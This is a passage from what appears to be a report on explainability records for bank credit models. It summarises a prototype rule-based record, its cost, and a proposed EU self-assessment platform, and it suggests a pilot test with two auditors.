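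*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) goes further by presenting a working prototype of its life-cycle-long record. The record stores a model's inputs and predictions, and a set of simple rules that must match every prediction so far. When a new case contradicts the rules, an algorithm repairs them and logs the change. The prototype tracked a small neural network that sorted abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. After 4,177 observations and 187 updates, it had 20 rules, each using at most three measurements.

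A bank would find this harder because a credit model may have hundreds of inputs, while the abalone network had seven. The prototype also ran LIME with 5,000 altered inputs for each observation. For 10,000 applications, that means 50 million runs of the model, or about 69 hours at 5 milliseconds each. Each record applies to one fixed model, so a bank that retrains every quarter would need four records a year, although it could reuse some of the stored applications. Producing a record also requires logging the model's behaviour, which a bank can't do if its supplier withholds access.

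The rules are only meant to match the model's recorded behaviour and may not show how it reaches its decisions, so the bank couldn't copy a rule into a refusal letter without testing it.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public platform where companies report yearly self-assessments, with a flag showing whether anyone has audited them. This would let an applicant compare lenders without buying any standards. But Teodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that the explainability gained from current methods "can hardly be quantified", and they call for standard measures without setting a pass mark. Their case study is about speech systems, so it offers no evidence on loans.

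The bank could test one of the proposed records over one quarter by keeping it alongside its usual files. It could then give each set to a different auditor and ask both to reconstruct the same 20 refusals. The bank would learn which set led to more correct answers, how long each auditor took, and whether the better record was worth the extra work.
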